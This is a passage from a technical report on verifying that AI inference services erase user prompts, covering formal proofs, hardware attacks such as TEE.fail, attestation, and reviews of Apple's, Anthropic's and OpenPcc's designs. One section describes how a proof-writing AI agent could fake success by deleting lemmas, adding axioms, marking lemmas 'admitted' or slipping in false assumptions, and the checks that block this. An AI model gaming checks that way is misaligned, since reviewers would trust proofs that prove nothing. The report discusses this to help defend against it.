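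The hardware model is a separate source of error. According to Klein and colleagues, the model behind seL4's proofs omits execution time, caches, the TLB and the boot process, and describes devices only in outline. Every step of the proof could therefore be valid and the system could still leak data through a stale TLB entry, like the one in the page example.

Researchers verified a model of the Arm hypervisor's code, and later checked the machine code of one hypervisor call as an experiment. They found a buffer overflow that was missing from the model. The machine code stored a page table index in a 32-bit register, so a caller could pass an index above 1,023 and make the hypervisor access memory beyond the end of the table.

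Additional proof work can reduce some of these gaps. The seL4 team removed the C compiler from its trusted computing base on some processors by using automatic tools to check that the compiled machine code matches the meaning of the C code that the proof assumes. Another option is a compiler with a correctness proof, such as CompCert. Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with random programs. They found no case where the version under development in early 2011 generated wrong code, although they found such bugs in every other C compiler they tested.

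Neither method is available yet for the GPU code in a serving engine, so Vosti's proof still assumes that the Triton compiler is correct. On an NVIDIA GPU, the code then passes through NVIDIA's closed-source assembler. The GPU's firmware is closed too, so NVIDIA would have to write the missing proof itself or let independent researchers examine the firmware.

### Attacks on the hardware

Physical attacks break a different assumption, that the machine behaves as designed even when an attacker has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected environments of Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they connected a device between the processor and a DDR5 memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing between them.

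The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. The researchers could work out a secret key by watching for repeated ciphertexts while a program used it. They recovered keys that Intel's system uses to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's confidential mode, which relies on the processor's attestation.

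The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. This exclusion matters a great deal to a customer who wants protection from the cloud provider, because the provider has both.

A proof about the hypervisor or the serving engine still holds after such an attack, but the customer no longer knows whether the verified software is running. Changing the memory encryption so that ciphertexts don't repeat would stop this particular method but require new hardware.

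### The dispute over provable guarantees

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. A related dispute is about how far proofs could protect people from powerful AI.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proofs are the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can do something mathematically impossible. They want AI systems this capable to run only on software and hardware proven to meet human requirements. AI would search for the proofs and a small, simple program would check them, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

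Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. A guarantee about the world also needs an accurate model and accurate measurements, and Dickson considers the most serious threats from AI far too complex to model in the necessary detail. He doubts that progress in AI will change this soon.

Supporters of proofs have accepted part of this criticism. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, define a guarantee relative to a model of the world and allow it to be a limit on the probability of harm. Klein and colleagues point out that testing rests on assumptions too. Testers rarely use the exact machine the software will run on, and they have to assume that their inputs are representative. For example, a test suite could exercise every path through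 a kernel's code and still miss a TLB error, because that error depends on the data in the page tables.

State reset is an easier case than the ones that concern Dickson most, because memory contents and the tokens in a reply are already symbols. A specification can refer to them directly, without a model of people or society. His objection still applies to the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, for example, no proof about the software could have ruled out a device on the memory bus. Together, the two positions suggest that a proof can rule out software leaks within a stated model, but that an operator needs other evidence that the model matches the machine.

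### Proving a smaller part

Nobody is likely to verify all of Linux or PyTorch soon, so the practical question is how much of the server can stay unverified without letting one user access another's data. Amazon split its hypervisor for this reason.

Klein and colleagues describe the same method working on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, whose mission computer ran flight software and an ordinary Linux system side by side on seL4. A team of professional attackers received full control of the Linux system, to simulate a successful break-in. They could not get out of it or disrupt the rest of the computer, although the same team had broken into an earlier version of the test vehicles. Klein and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the system secure but suggests that the proof's assumptions were realistic.

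Line counts alone can mislead a designer who wants a small trusted part. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) compares hypervisors of about 8,400 to 67,000 lines. It rates the seL4-based design far more secure than smaller ones because each virtual machine has its own isolated manager. The virtual machines share only the verified kernel, so a bug in one manager affects only one virtual machine.

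A serving engine is harder to divide, because it processes several users' tokens in the same batch. One possible split would follow Amazon's. A small verified component would hold the block tables, the reference counts and the record of which tokens each cached block contains. The scheduler would still choose which request runs next and which cached blocks to evict, but it would have to get every block from the component. A bug in the scheduler could delay Bob's request or waste memory, but it could not give Bob a block that still belonged to Alice.

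Verifying this component alone would not be enough, because a faulty GPU kernel or web server could still mix up the two users' data. Any claim that data was erased would also depend on the GPU driver and firmware.

Vosti suggests that a serving engine and its kernels can be verified for one GPU and a few families of models, and the Nitro Isolation Engine suggests the same for the core of a hypervisor. Both designs accepted restrictions to make the proof possible. Vosti uses fixed kernel settings, and Amazon's developers avoided advanced features of Rust. An operator who wants to run an unmodified vLLM on several GPUs has no comparable proof to build on.

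### Proofs written by AI systems

Large proofs cost so much mainly because people have to write them, and AI systems have recently become much better at this. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested a general coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on existing collections of lemmas. Lemmas are intermediate statements used to build larger proofs. Most of the lemmas tested came from Iris, the logic for reasoning about concurrent programs that Amazon used to verify its engine's locks.

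The Aria system gives an agent the name of one lemma. The agent reads the surrounding file, decides on an approach and writes a complete proof, which the proof assistant Coq then checks. If the proof fails, Aria returns the failing step and the statement that remains to be proved, and the agent tries again, up to 30 times.

The agent Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, including the locks that programs use to share data. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests, which seldom involved concurrency. Aria also proved all 318 lemmas in a collection where an earlier system had proved about one in eight.

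Coq's checker rejects invalid steps, but an agent can still avoid proving a lemma. It can delete the lemma, add the desired conclusion as an axiom, or mark the lemma as "admitted", which makes Coq accept it without proof. Aria blocks added axioms and admitted lemmas, and checks that no lemma has been deleted or changed. *IsabeLLM* (2026), which generates proofs in Isabelle, needs similar checks. It searches for "sorry", Isabelle's keyword for a missing proof, and removes references to facts the model invented.

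Aria's perfect score overstates how close AI is to verifying a new system. People had already written the definitions and divided the work into lemmas, which is often the hardest part of a proof. The original Iris proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues also had Aria prove 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported from Coq to Lean, another proof assistant. Aria could not copy these proofs from a Lean library, but Coq versions existed.

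Results on other systems code are mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes an seL4 example in which two reasoning models recognised the project but could not correctly use one of its specialised proof commands. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a verified file system, and a 2026 project that produced 10,000 lines of code and proof with AI help. These projects used different models, tools and amounts of feedback, so their results don't form a trend. Aria's agent could read Coq's error messages and try again, which may explain much of its success.

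AI would change which parts of a proof people have to read. A reviewer of Vosti could skip the proof even if an AI had written all of it, but would still have to read the 876 lines of specification for the engine and the 500 for the kernels, which together are about 2% as long as the proof. A useless invariant would make the proof fail, but the proof could succeed with a useless specification, such as the clean-start formula with its words in the wrong order, and nobody would notice without reading the formula.

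The reviewer also has to examine everything the proof assumes. Verus, for example, would accept a contract for one of Vosti's GPU kernels even if it were false. An AI trying to finish a proof might add such an assumption, so the checks on its work should list every new assumption for a person to approve. Someone also has to confirm that the operator built the running program from the verified source code.

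AI could probably help most with maintaining proofs. The seL4 team accepts no change to verified code until the proofs pass again. Following that rule would take a great deal of work for a serving engine that changes every week. If an agent could repair the proofs overnight, the engine's developers could follow the same rule, though a person would still need to review any update that changed the specification or its assumptions.

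## Judging the reset claim of a running service

Operators usually state a reset claim briefly, for example "we do not retain your prompts". An assessor, such as a customer's security engineer or an outside auditor, has to find out exactly what the claim covers and how much evidence supports it.

### A procedure for the assessor

1. Obtain the exact claim, including the moment from which it holds. "We do not retain your prompts" might become "one second after a reply ends or the user disconnects, no copy of the prompt remains in the memory, disks or logs of any machine we operate".
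2. Name the observer and the permitted flows. For this claim, the observer could be someone who copies every memory and disk after that second. The only permitted flow could be the number of tokens on the invoice.
3. List the components that the claim rests on. Follow one request through the service to find everything that handles the readable prompt, then add whatever the proofs take for granted, such as the compiler.
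4. For each component, record whether the evidence that it clears the prompt is a proof, a test or only the operator's assertion.
5. Check that the service runs the same version, with the same settings, as the evidence covers. Attestation can show this for some components.
6. Repeat the checks after each update.

Suppose an assessor records the following for a chat service:

| Component | Evidence that it clears the prompt | Evidence of what is running |
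|---|---|---|
| Load balancer | Assertion | Assertion |
| Web server | Test | Attestation |
| Serving engine | Proof for version 2.3 with prefix caching off | Attestation of version 2.4 |
| GPU firmware | Assertion | Attestation |
| Log store | Assertion | Assertion |

One surviving copy of the prompt makes the claim false, so a proof in one row can't compensate for an assertion in another. The operator could remove the load balancer from the list by having users encrypt their prompts with a key that the load balancer doesn't hold. The engine's developers would have to rerun the proof on version 2.4, and the assessor would have to check whether prefix caching is still off.

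### What attestation and public logs establish

Attestation begins when the server starts. Before each piece of software runs, the system computes a hash of it and adds the hash to a hardware register that programs can extend but not overwrite:

> new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value. The hardware signs this value with a private key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, points out that anyone who obtains the signing key can forge such signed reports.

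The report should also include a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old report, and it should be tied to the server's public key. If it isn't tied to the key, someone between the user and the server could forward a genuine report with their own key and then decrypt the prompt. *OpenPcc* prevents this by putting a hash of the random number and the server's key into the signed report.

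A hash is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. A transparency log supplies this information in a public list. The operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Apple lists every release of its Private Cloud Compute software in such a log, and a user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested hashes appear there. To run a version that saved prompts, Apple would have to leave a permanent public record of it.

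As with a GPU's firmware, neither mechanism shows that the software clears its state. Suppose release 12 of an engine erases each KV cache block after use, but a programmer accidentally breaks this in release 13. The hardware reports release 13 correctly, the log lists it, and users' devices accept it, but the users' prompts stay in memory.

An assessor therefore has to examine the code itself. If they read the source code, they also need evidence that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get an identical file. Without one, the assessor can use binary analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this takes more work and leaves more room for error.

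After engineers fix a flaw, the faulty release can still produce a genuine attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start such a release to obtain decryption keys. They also warn about debug mode, which lets an attacker watch a protected program as it runs. The assessor should check that users' devices and key servers reject both retired releases and debug mode.

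### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple claims that its Private Cloud Compute service retains no user data in any form after returning a response. The observers Apple considers include its own administrators and attackers with physical access to a server. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's commentary, notes that the claim can hold if Apple uses the service only to answer requests, but probably not if Apple also trains models there.

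Apple clears disks and memory differently. For disks, the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip, creates new random keys for the disk's data volume at every reboot and never stores them. Anything written earlier becomes unreadable, but only at a reboot, so the assessor should ask how often the servers restart.

The inference process deletes a request's data from memory when the request finishes. Apple also "periodically" recycles the address spaces that handled user data, to limit the harm from any data unexpectedly left there. A prompt that the inference process fails to delete could therefore remain in memory until the next recycling. The deletion at the end of each request is the least supported part of the reset claim, because Apple's post describes it without a proof or a test result.

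The strongest evidence is that Apple publishes the software image of every production release, which lets outsiders look for faults in the deletion code. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image, so a release could handle prompts for weeks before outsiders could inspect it. Apple publishes only part of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues add that outsiders can't reproduce the builds and that the programs lack symbols, the function names that make compiled code easier to follow.

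The researchers also found that the running service differed from its published source. The source checks the signature on one of the tokens that authorise requests, but Apple's servers still accepted the token when the researchers replaced its signature with zeros. This check controls who may use the service and is unrelated to deletion, but the result shows why an assessor can't infer a server's behaviour from source code alone. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation and left the checks unchanged.

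Configuration files have caused a similar problem. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes a flaw that could let an attacker add a configuration file and send a server's logs elsewhere. The attestation apparently covered programs but not such files, so an altered server would have looked the same as a clean one. The logs contained details such as token counts and response times. The researcher tested the attack only in Apple's research environment, and Apple has since fixed the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026).

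*OpenPcc* objects more generally that Apple both runs the service and makes the hardware that attests to it. Apple's newer version, which runs on Google's servers, partly addresses this by requiring attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors for components that an attacker could use to extract user data. When Apple announced this version in June 2026, it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. An assessor should therefore find out which version handled a request and which protections were active that day.

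### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes a design for accelerators that lack full confidential-computing support. A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine. It decrypts prompts and model weights, passes them to the accelerator and encrypts the replies. The rest of the inference server handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it often without putting prompts at risk.

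A key server releases the decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation report. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them.

The best argument for this design is that an assessor would have to trust only a small amount of code on the inference server. Anthropic aims to keep prompts confidential as long as the loader runs correctly, whatever the rest of the system does. Amazon followed similar reasoning when it moved isolation into a small part of its hypervisor.

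However, the post covers who can read the data and contains no commitment that the loader or the accelerator will erase a prompt at any particular time. An assessor of state reset would therefore have no claim to examine. A loader that kept every prompt in its own memory could satisfy the published description.

The design also has gaps in confidentiality. A separate server reads each prompt in plain text to turn it into tokens, and Anthropic's post does not cover that server's security. Anthropic also relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established.

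Anthropic presents the design as a sketch of early research, so it isn't evidence that the company's public service works this way. The white paper also isn't a comprehensive security review. It does require that customers be able to audit the path of their data and confirm that the system doesn't save, copy or log it, which would help with a reset claim.

### OpenPcc

*OpenPcc* makes the most specific erasure claim of the three designs. The server wipes the KV cache entries, the decrypted prompt, and any keys made for the request before sending the response. The prototype runs Llama-3 8B in vLLM on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both in confidential mode.

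The speed tests time the first token separately from the rest, which suggests that the server sends its reply in pieces. If so, it can't wipe the KV cache before the first piece leaves, because it needs the cache until it has computed the last token. The claim can then mean at most that the server wipes the cache before the last piece leaves.

The strongest evidence concerns the attestation. A verification service run by Intel signs a single report covering both the processor and the GPU, so the operator of the running service isn't vouching for itself. The report is also linked to the server's key, which prevents the substitution described earlier.

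The wipe is the weakest part of the reset claim. The experiments measure speed, its designers' main practical concern, and show a median increase of 6.73% in the time to the first token. They don't include a search of memory after a reply. According to the security analysis, the next request also overwrites the GPU's memory because confidential mode blocks outside access. But blocking access doesn't overwrite anything, and data that stays in memory until the next request replaces it has been kept past the deadline. The assessor would also need to know whether the prototype switches off vLLM's prefix caching.

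The attestation checks also have weaknesses. The client accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate". The checks listed for the prototype include a hash of the virtual machine's firmware but no hash of vLLM or the wiping code. If that list is complete, an operator could remove the wiping code and still pass attestation.

### Marker tests

Tests can supply some of the missing evidence. They also exercise the compiled program, the drivers and the firmware, which proofs often take for granted. The search for a planted random string, described earlier, gives better evidence with a few extra steps:

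1. Start the server with its production settings and send a prompt containing a random marker, using a new marker for each trial.
2. Search memory while the server is still working on the request. The search should find the marker. If it doesn't, a later failure to find it means nothing.
3. Let the reply finish, wait until the claimed deadline and search memory, disks and logs.
4. Serve other users' requests and search again, because the engine may have copied the data while moving cache blocks.
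5. Send a fixed prompt and compare its logits, bit by bit, with those from a freshly started server.

If the marker contains 128 random bits, a match is almost certainly a real leak. An H200's 141 GB of memory has about 2^37 positions where a match could begin, so the chance that unrelated data matches anywhere is less than one in 10^27. The tester also has to search for the marker's token numbers and its key and value vectors. The tester can learn what the vectors look like by processing the same prompt on a separate copy of the model.

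Comparing logits tests whether old data affects later answers. Both runs need the same sampler state, batch and engine settings. Otherwise, rounding differences can look like a leak. The tester should first compare two freshly started servers to measure how much the logits vary without an earlier request.

A customer usually can't search the memory of a provider's servers. Apple removed remote shells and debugging tools from its servers, which protects users but also prevents such a search. Apple instead offers researchers a virtual environment that runs slightly modified server software on a Mac, and has promised access to live servers in a research mode. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes rewards for reporting faults in the service's privacy claims. A test in the virtual environment could expose a mistake in the deletion code, but not one that occurs only on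 production hardware.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose each trial leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no leak in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest leak rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, this gives p ≈ 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%.

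A leak rate of 0.1% may still be far too high. A service that answers a million requests a day could leak 1,000 times a day and remain within that bound. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a leak. At ten seconds per trial on one server, these would take almost a year, whereas the 3,000 trials needed for the 0.1% bound take a little over eight hours.

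The calculation also assumes that the search finds every leak. The tester can check this by switching off the wipe in a test copy of the service and counting how often the search finds the marker. If it finds only half of these deliberate leaks, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

Trials on one server may not be independent. For example, if a leak depends on how memory was arranged at start-up, 100 trials after each of 30 restarts provide little more information than 30 trials, which give a bound of 9.5%.

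Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If users cancel 1% of requests and the tester copies this pattern, 3,000 trials include only about 30 cancellations. The bound for cancelled requests is also about 9.5%, even though a cancellation caused the ChatGPT connection-pool leak. The tester should therefore run a separate series for each risky condition, such as cancelled requests, crashes and a full cache. None of these bounds covers an attacker who finds a condition the tester never tried.

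Dittmar and colleagues don't give a number of trials for their finding about Apple's responses, so an assessor can't calculate a bound from it.

### Signs of a weak claim

Several warning signs are visible before any testing starts:

- The operator offers a proof about a design as a proof about the code. The theorems about Mirage, for example, don't cover its code.
- The proof concerns a different component. In May 2026, Apple published a post on formally verifying corecrypto, its cryptographic library. Such a proof can support a claim about encryption, but not one about deleting a prompt after decryption.
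- An audit covers a different process. EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) gives a favourable opinion on how Apple prepares its servers for use, but expressly gives no assurance about the integrity of its AI services.
- The designers count planned features as finished ones. *OpenPcc* gives itself full marks for reproducible builds and user anonymity in a comparison with six other systems, but later lists the work needed for both as still to be done.
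- The operator describes the service as "stateless" without naming an observer or a deadline, or specifying whether the word refers to the model or the server.
- The evidence has no version number or date, so nobody can tell whether it applies to the software that is running now.
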